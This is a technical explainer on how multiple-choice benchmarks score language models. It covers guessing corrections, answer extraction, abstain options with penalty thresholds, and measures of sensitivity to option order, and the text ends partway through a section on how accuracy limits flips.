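A model that picks at random from k options gets 1/k of the questions right on average, which is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Random text scores almost zero on free-form questions. A multiple-choice score therefore includes some lucky guesses, and a standard method can estimate how many.

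Assume that a model knows the answers to a share *q* of the questions and always gets those right. On the rest, a share of 1 − *q*, it guesses evenly among the k options and is right 1/k of the time. This is the know-or-guess model:

accuracy = q + (1 − q)/k

Solving for *q* gives

q = (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1)

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions, then q = (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3 = 0.60. The model answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and another 10% by luck, which is a quarter of the remaining 40%. With ten options, the same score would imply that it answers about 67% correctly without guessing.

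The formula is only as good as its assumption that a model either knows the answer or has no idea. Models often know something in between. A model might not know what causes the seasons but be sure that the Sun's brightness and the speed of Earth's rotation have nothing to do with it. It then guesses between two options and is right half the time. If it can do this on every question it doesn't know, a score of 70% means that

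0.70 = q + (1 − q)/2

and so q = 0.40. The standard formula would overstate its knowledge by 20 points.

The error can also go the other way. A model may hold a misconception that is among the options, such as the idea that the seasons depend on Earth's distance from the Sun. It then picks that option instead of guessing, so it never gets the question right by luck. The table gives the values of *q* that fit the same observed score of 70% on four-option questions.

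| What the model does when it doesn't know the answer | Share it knows (q) |
|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 60% |
| Rules out one distractor and guesses among three | 55% |
| Rules out two distractors and guesses between two | 40% |
| Always picks a distractor that matches its misconception | 70% |

An evaluator therefore can't tell from a score of 70% which of these models they have tested. Adding options doesn't fix this either, because a distractor that the model can rule out at once doesn't lower its chance of guessing right. Balepur and colleagues found this problem in MMLU-Pro, where their checkers flagged implausible distractors in 17% of questions, compared with 7% in MMLU.

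The formula can give impossible results. The smallest Flan-T5 model scored 17.0% on GSM-MC, which would mean that it could answer −11% of the questions without guessing. Random guessing would score higher, so the distractors must have made the model less likely to choose the correct answer. This may be because they came from a pool that included the model's own earlier mistakes.

To test the know-or-guess model directly, an evaluator can put the same questions to a model in both formats, use its free-form accuracy as *q* and see whether the formula predicts its multiple-choice score. Raman and colleagues call the difference exploitation:

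E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k]

Here A_MC is accuracy with options and A_FT is free-form accuracy. A model with a free-form accuracy of 60% should score 70% on four options. If it scores 82%, E is 12 points, or 12 correct answers per 100 questions that neither knowledge nor blind guessing explains. The researchers tested 27 models that could reason over the options before choosing, and nearly all beat the prediction. The options therefore raise scores by more than blind guessing would, though this doesn't show how closely the two kinds of score agree overall.

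### Getting the letter out of the text

Grading is a lookup only once the program has a letter, and extracting one from generated text can still go wrong.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) measured how much the extraction method matters. They ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions, and extracted the choices from the same responses in two ways. One method used a program that searches for fixed patterns, as MMLU-Pro's does. The other used xFinder, a language model trained to identify the option chosen in a response. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

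| Prompt | Pattern search | xFinder | Responses where the pattern search found no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 57.8% | 59.7% | 5.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 57.6% | 60.3% | 8.2% |
| Instruction to answer in a fixed format | 57.7% | 58.0% | 0.6% |
| Five solved examples | 60.3% | 60.7% | 0.8% |

The measured benefit of chain-of-thought prompting depends on the extraction method. With the pattern search, models score about the same whether they write out their reasoning (57.6%) or answer in a fixed format (57.7%). With xFinder, writing out the reasoning raises accuracy by 2.3 points. The pattern search missed this gain because it failed to extract an answer from 8.2% of the responses.

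A fixed format makes answers easier to extract but can lower models' scores, especially in science and maths. In those subjects, xFinder scored the models at 47.2% with chain-of-thought and 43.6% with the fixed format. In the humanities, the models scored 55.0% with both prompts.

Neither program identifies the choice in a response as well as people do. Four annotators labelled the choices in 1,000 responses, and Molfese and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to compare their labels with each program's. On chain-of-thought responses, kappa was 0.97 among the annotators, 0.84 between the annotators and the pattern search, and about 0.90 between the annotators and the two versions of xFinder. With the fixed format, kappa between the annotators and each program was about 0.98.

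Some responses contain no clear choice to extract. A response may pair a letter with the text of a different option, as in "Answer: A. the tilt of Earth's rotation axis" when the tilt is option C. Its reasoning may also contradict its final answer. In one real response, the reasoning was that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but the final answer was "B. Africa". The annotators labelled such responses invalid, but xFinder tends to output a letter anyway. The researchers built 1,000 responses in which the reasoning contradicts the final answer, and the better version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them.

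xFinder also sometimes answers the question itself. When the researchers gave it ambiguous responses that didn't settle on any option, the smaller version still reported a letter for up to 96.9% of the MMLU-Redux questions. The larger version did so less often, but on that benchmark the letters it reported were correct 68% to 75% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that never chose an option could thus get credit for what the extraction program knows.

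## What an abstain option adds and how it is scored

An ordinary multiple-choice question forces a model to pick an answer even when it doesn't know, and a lucky guess earns the same point as knowledge. Some evaluators therefore add an abstain option, which lets the model decline to pick any of the other choices. Whether this improves the test depends largely on when models abstain, and they do so less consistently than evaluators would like.

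### Three options that look alike

Abstain options have three common wordings that mean different things, though evaluators often treat them as interchangeable. The table shows when each would be right for the seasons question, whose key is the tilt of Earth's axis.

| Wording | What it is about | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | The model | The model can't tell whether the tilt or the distance causes the seasons. |
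| "None of the above" | The list | The evaluator has replaced the tilt with a wrong answer, such as the pull of the Moon. |
| "Cannot be determined" | The question | The question is instead "Which season is it in June?", which has no answer unless it names a hemisphere. |

An evaluator can mark "none of the above" or "cannot be determined" as the correct answer and grade it like any other option. "I don't know" can't be the correct answer, because whether it is true depends on the model. A model that chooses "none of the above" when the tilt is listed has made a mistake about astronomy. If it chooses "I don't know", it may have described its own state correctly, and the evaluator has to decide how to score that.

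### What a forced choice hides

With an abstain option, a response can be right, wrong or an abstention, much like the three grades in SimpleQA. The evaluator can then report how many questions the model answered and how often those answers were right.

When a model must answer every question, a score of 70% doesn't show how many of its right answers were guesses. If it abstained on exactly the questions it couldn't answer correctly without guessing, its score would be the share of questions it can answer reliably.

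Accuracy alone can also rank models misleadingly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's free-form questions, where a model can decline in its own words. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions it didn't get right. When the researchers told both models always to give their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

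### Scoring an abstention

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0. If a model's best option has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average. That is more than abstaining earns whenever *p* is above zero, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

Some human exams deal with this by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE among them. The classical rule, formula scoring, deducts 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options without the abstain option. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so on average it earns

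1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

With four options, each wrong answer loses a third of a point. A model that answers every question and gets 70% right has a formula score of 0.70 − 0.30/3 = 0.60, which is also the know-or-guess estimate of the share of questions it knows. Under this rule, blind guesses earn zero points on average. A model that can rule out two of the four options still gains by guessing, because each guess earns an average of 0.50 − 0.50/3 ≈ 0.33 points.

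A larger penalty demands more confidence. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the evaluator sets L/(1 + L) equal to *t* and solves for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 75% confident earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average by answering, the same as by abstaining. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The table gives the average points for answering at three levels of confidence. The model should abstain wherever the number is negative.

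| Threshold t | Penalty L | 25% confident | 60% confident | 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 (formula scoring, four options) | 1/3 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.50 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

An evaluator who wants to avoid negative marks can create the same incentive by awarding *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If *t* is 0.75, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 75% confident.

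### The case for stating the threshold

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models make things up partly because benchmarks reward guessing. Developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, so they favor a model that always guesses over an otherwise identical one that expresses uncertainty. Of ten influential evaluations they examined, nine, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

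One proposal is to state the confidence threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks. The prompt would ask the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and explain that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points while "I don't know" scores zero. Researchers have used penalties before, but mostly without telling the model. A model that doesn't know the penalty can't adjust how readily it answers, so harsher penalties favor more cautious models. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can in principle do best at every threshold.

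The final version of this work, a 2026 paper, tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers compared each model with a more cautious version of itself, which wrote two answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. On plain accuracy, the cautious version of GPT-5 scored 0.42 and the original scored 0.49. The researchers then stated in the prompt that abstaining would earn half a point, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 point per mistake. Scored with that penalty, the cautious version got 0.30 and the original got 0.18. The other three models showed the same reversal.

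The cautious versions also won when the researchers applied the penalty without stating any scoring rule in the prompt, so the penalty alone would have been enough to put them ahead. Stating the rule mainly helped the ordinary versions. Grok 4's penalised score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models still adjusted too little. When the prompt offered 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four ordinary versions scored below zero on the penalty scale, so each would have done better by declining every question.

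The researchers concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Their three outcomes also don't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912".

The closest thing to an empirical reply to the argument about incentives is RiskEval, a 2026 test that varies the penalty for wrong answers. According to *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026), it found that models often fail to abstain when uncertain, even when a high penalty makes abstaining the better choice. This doesn't refute the argument, which concerns what developers will train models to do, but it does mean that evaluators can't count on today's models to follow a threshold just because the prompt contains one.

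### When the right answer is missing

To choose "none of the above" correctly, a model has to reject every other option, and models have long been bad at this. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option of MMLU questions with "none of the above", which made it the right choice wherever the original last option had been correct. Accuracy fell, and even a model with 52 billion parameters chose the new option too rarely. Showing it 20 solved examples instead of 5 didn't help.

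*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with 28 later models. When "none of the above" was the correct answer on MMLU, performance fell by 30% to 50%, regardless of model size. The drop was 14.6% in mathematical reasoning and 48.1% in business ethics, probably because a model can calculate a number and check whether it is listed, whereas in ethics it can only choose the option that seems best.

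*Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) introduces Abstain-QA, a dataset of 2,900 questions. They come from MMLU, from Pop-QA, which has simple questions about named entities, and from a new set about the ragas of South Indian classical music. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above" in a random position. In half of the questions, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, so the abstain option became correct.

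GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, abstained on only 26.0% of the MMLU questions without a key, and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 2.4%. On Pop-QA, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 83.6% of such questions. Warning GPT-4 Turbo about the consequences of wrong answers and having it reason step by step raised its abstention rate on the MMLU questions without a key to 59.0%. Its accuracy on the MMLU questions with a key also rose slightly, from 77.0% to 79.2%.

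Some of these results are hard to interpret because the abstain option covers both "none of the above" and "I don't know". If the correct answer is listed and the model abstains, the scoring counts this as a failure. That is reasonable if the model chose the option as "none of the above", but it may have chosen it as "I don't know".

Kim and Jung removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option maths questions in MMLU-Pro, so that abstaining was always right, and let the model either choose one of the nine remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". The prompt gave the scoring as 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid. GPT-5 got 98.3% of the original questions right but abstained on only 88.4% of the altered ones. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 96.7% and 79.3%, and for the small GPT-4.1-nano 78.1%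 and 47.8%.

Models fail this way even on questions they can answer. Kim and Jung separately examined the questions that a model had solved in every repeated run when the correct option was present. With that option removed, GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. The problem seems worse outside maths. Among 340 MMLU questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 42.2% of the time on those it had reliably solved.

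The size of the penalty made almost no difference. On maths questions that it reliably solved, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. But this is weak evidence about the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. Since a right answer earned 4 points, the three penalties correspond to thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that has worked out the answer and can't find it among the options should have almost no confidence in any of them, so it should abstain under all three penalties.

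The instructions mattered much more. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the maths questions it had reliably solved. The figure was 32.5% when the prompt advised abstaining if uncertain, but 9.1% when it said to abstain if no option was valid. Advice about uncertainty may not lead a model to abstain when it has high confidence in its own calculation.

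### Do models abstain because they are unsure?

An abstention is informative only if the model abstains because it lacks confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions. They gave each question four options, with the wrong ones generated by a language model. They first made GPT-4o choose one of the four and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice, rescaled to match its actual accuracy. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

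GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose. With abstaining as a fifth option, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence when it had to choose predicted whether it would later abstain, and this effect was about ten times as strong as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant sources. At about 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. But confidence alone fit the abstentions only loosely, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

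The researchers then changed the confidence directly. They recorded the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, on questions where it was more confident and less confident, and added the difference to its activity while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that some internal signal controls abstention, but it is less certain that the signal is purely confidence. The researchers had measured confidence as the gap between the best real option and the abstain option, so the push may have acted partly on the inclination to abstain itself.

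In a final experiment, the prompt stated a confidence threshold for answering. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too readily. At a stated threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer even when it was 80% confident. Gemma barely responded to the same prompt and needed a rephrased one.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a less favorable conclusion in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They added "Unknown" to true/false logic problems and to four-option questions, none of which needed it. The main experiments in the paper's current version use three recent models. The table gives accuracy before and after "Unknown" was added for FLD, one of the two logic datasets, and for two of the four multiple-choice sets. LogiQA consists of reasoning questions from Chinese civil-service exams.

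| Model | FLD accuracy | Chose "Unknown" | LogiQA accuracy | Chose "Unknown" | MMLU accuracy | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% → 53.0% | 42.4% | 73.4% → 69.2% | 3.6% | 89.2% → 88.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% → 23.2% | 69.4% | 50.6% → 50.2% | 5.6% | 76.1% → 75.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% → 54.1% | 38.6% | 69.7% → 68.1% | 7.4% | 90.1% → 90.1% | 1.8% |

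Across both logic datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Labeling the three choices with letters, as in a multiple-choice question, changed little. The wording of the abstain option hardly mattered either. "I don't know" and "Indeterminate" worked like "Unknown", and so did random words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", which shifted the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

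Ling and colleagues conclude that merely adding an extra option triggers abstention, even on problems the models can solve. Their main evidence is that the models got about 66% of the problems they had abstained on right once "Unknown" was removed. But guessing gets 50% on true/false problems, so by the know-or-guess formula, the models knew roughly 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 32% of the answers. The models had also got about 79% right over all the problems, so they were abstaining on the harder ones.

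The written reasoning doesn't clearly show hidden knowledge either. An automatic reader judged that it pointed to the right answer in 40.6% of these abstentions and to the wrong one in 37.4%. The models also abstained more often on problems that needed more steps. All this is what one would expect if the models were unsure. Even the results with random words fit this explanation, if a model treats any spare option as a way to decline.

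However, confidence can't explain why the effect is so strong on logic problems and so weak elsewhere. By the same formula, GPT-5.4-nano could answer about 24% of FLD's logic problems and 34% of LogiQA's exam questions without guessing. Its confidence was low on both, yet it abstained on 69.4% of FLD and only 5.6% of LogiQA. The difference is probably due to what the extra option means in each task. An exam question with four options is supposed to have the right answer among them, but a statement in a logic problem may follow from the premises, contradict them or do neither. The full versions of both logic datasets contain problems whose correct answer is "Unknown".

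The models' own explanations fit this account. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, they gave the problem, not their own limitations, as the reason in at least 94.6% of cases. So on logic problems, "Unknown" seems to work as "cannot be determined", and a model that chooses it often misjudges the problem. The artefact reading explains why the option does so much harm on these problems, while the confidence reading better explains which questions a model abstains on, both on SimpleQA and within the logic sets.

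How often a model abstains also depends on its training and size. Among Google's smaller Gemma 4 models, the versions trained to follow instructions abstained much more than the versions without that training, but the difference mostly disappeared in the two largest models. Comparing models of different sizes with an abstain option may therefore measure their tendency to abstain as well as their knowledge.

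### A changed answer as a sign of doubt

Small models often ignore an "I don't know" option, but adding one can still help detect uncertainty. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks each question twice, first with four options and then with "I don't know" added at a random position. The method keeps the model's answer if it is the same both times and otherwise records an abstention.

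One study tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On average, the models got 40.25% of the questions wrong. Offering "I don't know" as an option reduced this only to 38.00%, because the models rarely chose it. Counting every answer that changed when the option was added as an abstention reduced it to 20.12%, but also turned about 9 right answers per 100 questions into abstentions. Most of the changes were from one real option to another. On MMLU-Pro, one Qwen model changed 2 of its wrong answers to "I don't know" and 21 to a different real option.

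It isn't clear whether the "I don't know" option itself causes the improvement. Inserting an option moves every option below it to a new letter, and this alone can change a model's answer. The study had no control run that shifted the options in the same way without offering a way to decline. The method also helps less the more accurate a model already is, and the study didn't test it with chain-of-thought prompting.

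### Wording, penalty and placement

When someone has checked a converted question's answer key, "I don't know" is the natural abstain option. "None of the above" belongs in a test only if it is sometimes correct, so the evaluator should remove the correct answer from the options in a known share of the questions and tell the model that this can happen. Similarly, "Cannot be determined" belongs only if some questions have no answer. If the evaluator combines these wordings into one option, they can't tell what an abstention meant.

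Running the same questions without the abstain option also shows how many right and wrong answers the abstentions replace. For GPT-4o, the option removed 22.9 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 33.7 right ones. It therefore raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 33.7/22.9 ≈ 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%. For the small models in *Second Guess*, it raises the score once the penalty reaches about half a point.

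The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how much harm it would do, which is greater for a prescription than for a pub quiz. Since readers will disagree about the penalty, the most useful report gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then choose their own penalty L and subtract L times the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. If the evaluator has a particular penalty in mind, the prompt should state it, and several runs with different stated penalties will show whether the model responds to them.

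The position of the abstain option seems to have little effect on how often models abstain. When Ling and colleagues put "Unknown" first, second or third in the true/false problems, the abstention rate varied by at most 4.1 points. Position matters more when an evaluator cancels out a model's preference for certain positions by reordering the options so that each appears in every position equally often. If the abstain option always stays last, as in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, no other option ever appears there. If that last option is labelled E, a model's bias against the letter E would then look like reluctance to abstain.

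Moving all five options through all five places solves this, but it takes one more run per question. "None of the above" then has to become "none of the other options", because "above" makes no sense at the top of a list. Kim and Jung's method avoids the issue by having the model write "ABSTAIN" instead of choosing a lettered option. This works when a program reads the generated text, but comparing only the probabilities of the letters would miss it.

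## How sensitivity to option order is defined and measured

Suppose a model answers C to the seasons question and gets the point, because C is the tilt of Earth's axis. It may know the answer. It may also prefer the letter C or the third place in a list, or it may have picked C this time and would pick A if asked again. One run in one order can't tell these apart. At least four effects can influence the answers:

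- order sensitivity, where the model's choice changes because the same options come in another order
- letter bias, a preference for a symbol such as "C", whatever option it labels
- position bias, a preference for a place in the list, such as third or last, whatever its symbol
- run-to-run variation, where the model gives different answers to an identical prompt.

Letter bias and position bias both produce selection bias, a model's tendency across a whole set of questions to choose certain letters regardless of the options they label. Order sensitivity, by contrast, shows up on individual questions.

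### Separating letters from places

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, A always comes first and B second. If a model picks A too often, it may favour either the letter or the first position. Reordering the options doesn't show which, because whichever option comes first is still labelled A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D, and notes that such a test can't separate the two preferences.

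To separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, an evaluator has to break the link between the two. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, did this in two ways. They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and any remaining preference for B had to be for the symbol. They also removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text, so that only the positions remained. Shuffled letters make an odd prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. Removing the letters also changes how the evaluator reads the model's answer.

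Other designs keep either each option's label or its position fixed. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, moved each option together with its label. A bias towards the label C then favours the same option in every order, so it can't by itself change the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SystemOneBias*, kept the options in the same order and changed their labels.

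| What the evaluator changes | Letter of each option | Place of each option | Preference that can change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, with A always first | Changes | Changes | Letter or place |
| Order, with labels attached to options | Stays | Changes | Place |
| Labels only | Changes | Stays | Letter |

The number of answers that change also depends on the new labels. JEV-27B-VL, one of the models Li and colleagues tested, changed 2.18% of its answers when numbers replaced the letters, but 14.28% when the letters were in reverse order.

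### Rotations and balance

Four options have 4! = 24 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. Evaluators therefore often use only the k rotations, which shift the list one place at a time and move the last option to the top. Zheng and colleagues call this cyclic permutation. These are the rotations of the seasons question:

| Rotation | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | distance | speed | tilt | brightness |
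| 1 | brightness | distance | speed | tilt |
| 2 | tilt | brightness | distance | speed |
| 3 | speed | tilt | brightness | distance |

Number both the options and the places from 0 to k − 1. Rotation *s* puts option *j* at place

(j + s) mod k

where "mod k" means the remainder after division by k. As *s* runs from 0 to k − 1, this expression takes each value exactly once, so every option visits every place once. A set of orders is balanced if every option appears equally often at every place. Rotations are one of several balanced sets of k orders. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, use random Latin squares, grids in which each option appears once in every row and every column.

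In a balanced set of orderings, each option appears under each letter equally often, so a model that chooses the same answer to a question in every ordering chooses each letter equally often. If a model chooses some letters more often than others, the benchmark's placement of correct answers can't be the cause.

Rotations still miss some flips because they leave out most of the possible orders. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) ran some models on all 24 orders of four-option questions. On average, 47.2% of the questions flipped somewhere among the 24 orders, but only 37.7% flipped among the four rotations. The two measures still ranked the model-benchmark combinations almost identically.

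Before reordering the answer options, an evaluator has to reword or drop those such as "all of the above" and "none of the above". In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found such options in 78 of 1,140 MMLU questions.

### Counting changed answers

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes across the orders tried. For N questions,

F = (number of questions with more than one chosen content) / N

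The count of flips has to compare the content of the chosen options, not their letters, because a model with a stable answer must change its letter as the option moves. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It answered "A" in all four rotations, and so chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn, which counts as a flip even though the letter never changed.

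The flip rate can rise but not fall as an evaluator tries more orders. In *Maya a1* (2026), two random orders exposed 56% of the unstable five-option questions and four exposed 92%, so flip rates are comparable only if they use the same number of orders. Liu and colleagues also report a pairwise flip rate, the share of pairs of orders that give different answers. If a model chooses the tilt in three rotations and the distance in the fourth, three of the six pairs give different answers, so the question adds 1 to the count of flips but only 0.5 to the pairwise count.

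Neither rate uses the key, so neither shows whether a change did any harm. To measure the loss of correct answers, Song and colleagues start with the questions a model gets right in the original order and count how many stay right in every later order:

loss after t orders = 1 − (questions right in all t orders) / (questions right in the first order)

A question counts as lost if the model gets it wrong in any order, even if it gets it right in a later one. If a model starts with 80 correct answers and answers 60 of those questions correctly in every order, the loss is 25%.

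### Measuring the spread over letters

To measure selection bias, an evaluator can count how often a model chooses each letter. The selection rate of letter *r* is

f_r = (answers that choose letter r) / (all answers)

A model with no selection bias would choose each of four letters 25% of the time under balanced orders. The standard deviation of the rates measures how far they depart from this:

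std(f) = √[(1/k) × Σ (f_r − 1/k)²]

In a single order these rates can mislead. If a benchmark puts 40% of its keys at C, a perfect model chooses C 40% of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore use recall, the share of questions with their key at a given letter that the model gets right. Their measure, RStd, is the standard deviation of recall across the letters:

RStd = √[(1/k) × Σ (R_r − R̄)²]

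Here R_r is the recall for letter *r*, and R̄ is the average of the k recalls. A model that answers every question correctly has an RStd of zero, however the correct answers are distributed among the letters.

But when each question is asked in only one order, recall at A and recall at D come from different questions, and one group may be harder. Hanna and Feng showed this with a method in which position can't matter. They gave models one option at a time, without a letter, asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and took the option with the highest score as the answer. GPT-4.1 mini still had an RStd of 3.20 percentage points on MMLU. In 41 questions, the correct answer was an option such as "all of the above", which makes little sense alone, and in 37 of these it was at D. Without these questions, the model's accuracy when the correct answer was at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

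Rotations remove this problem because each question appears once with its key at each letter. Let A_j be the accuracy when every key is at letter *j*. The standard deviation of these k accuracies is the balanced RStd, and the gap between the best and the worst is the placement range:

placement range = max A_j − min A_j

If a model scores 80% when the correct answer is always option A, 72% when it is always B, 70% when it is always C and 66% when it is always D, its placement range is 14 points (80 − 66).

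### Splitting selection bias into two factors

Ok and colleagues proved that, over balanced orders, the standard deviation of the letter selection rates is exactly the product of two quantities:

std(f) = F × std(g)

F is the flip rate. For the questions that flip, g_r is the share of answers that choose letter *r*. The positional skew, std(g), is the standard deviation of these shares and measures how unevenly the answers are spread over the letters.

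1. If a question doesn't flip, the model chooses the same content in every order. That content visits each letter equally often, so each letter gets 1/k of the answers to this question.
2. These stable questions make up a share 1 − F of the total, and the flipping questions make up F. Averaging over both groups gives f_r = (1 − F)/k + F × g_r.
3. Subtracting 1/k from both sides leaves f_r − 1/k = F × (g_r − 1/k).
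4. Every letter's deviation from an even share is therefore F times its deviation among the flipping questions alone. Squaring the deviations, averaging them and taking the root gives std(f) = F × std(g).

Take four questions and four rotations, which make 16 answers. Model X keeps to one content on three questions and always answers "A" on the fourth. The stable questions give each letter three answers, and the fourth question adds four more to A. The letters therefore get 7, 3, 3 and 3 answers, or shares of 0.4375, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.1875. Their standard deviation is

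√[(0.1875² + 3 × 0.0625²) / 4] ≈ 0.108

One question in four flips, so F = 0.25. All its answers are at A, so the shares in g are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.433. The product, 0.25 × 0.433, is again 0.108.

Model Y flips on two of the four questions, and its eight answers to those two are split 5, 1, 1 and 1 across the four option letters. Its two stable questions add two answers to each letter, so its totals are also 7, 3, 3 and 3.

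| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to flipping questions at A, B, C, D | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1 |
| All answers at A, B, C, D | 7, 3, 3, 3 | 7, 3, 3, 3 |
| Flip rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.217 |
| Standard deviation of selection rates | 0.108 | 0.108 |

Letter counts alone can't distinguish the two models, though Model Y flips twice as often. At the extreme, a model could answer one question "A" in every rotation, another "B", another "C" and another "D". All four questions would flip, but each letter would get a quarter of the answers, so the standard deviation would be zero. Under balanced orders, selection bias therefore always comes with flips, but the reverse isn't true.

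The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips or favours a letter. It also requires each option to appear equally often at each letter. If an evaluator uses only rotations 0 and 1 of the seasons question, a model that always chooses the tilt puts half its answers at C and half at D without flipping. With four randomly chosen orders, Ok and colleagues found that the product typically differed from the true standard deviation by about a sixth. Subtracting the unevenness that the stable questions contribute makes the identity exact again.

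Balanced RStd splits in a similar way. If S is the share of questions that the model gets right in every rotation, and h_j is its accuracy on the flipping questions when their key is at letter *j*, then

A_j = S + F × h_j

S is the same for every letter, so balanced RStd equals F × std(h), and the placement range equals F × (max h_j − min h_j). If Model X's three stable answers are right, it scores 100% when all the correct options are placed at A and 75% when they are all placed at any other letter, so its placement range is 25 points.

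A flip affects the placement range only if the model sometimes chooses the key. Suppose a model answers the seasons question with distance, speed, distance and speed in the four rotations, and these answers fall at A, C, C and A. The question flips, and the positions of its answers add to the skew. But it adds nothing to the placement range, because the model never chooses the key, the tilt.

In practice, one kind of measure can also improve while the other barely changes. When Hanna and Feng told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering MMLU questions, its balanced RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81 points, but its flip rate, the share of questions on which it changed its answer, only fell from 54.7% to 53.3%. Since balanced RStd is F × std(h), almost all of the improvement in it came from a more even h.

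### How accuracy limits flips and hides them

A question can't flip unless the model gets it wrong at least once, since only one option is the key. Over k rotations of N questions, a model with average accuracy A gives N × k × (1 − A) wrong answers. Even if each of these falls on a different question, the flip rate can't exceed

min(1, k × (1 − A))

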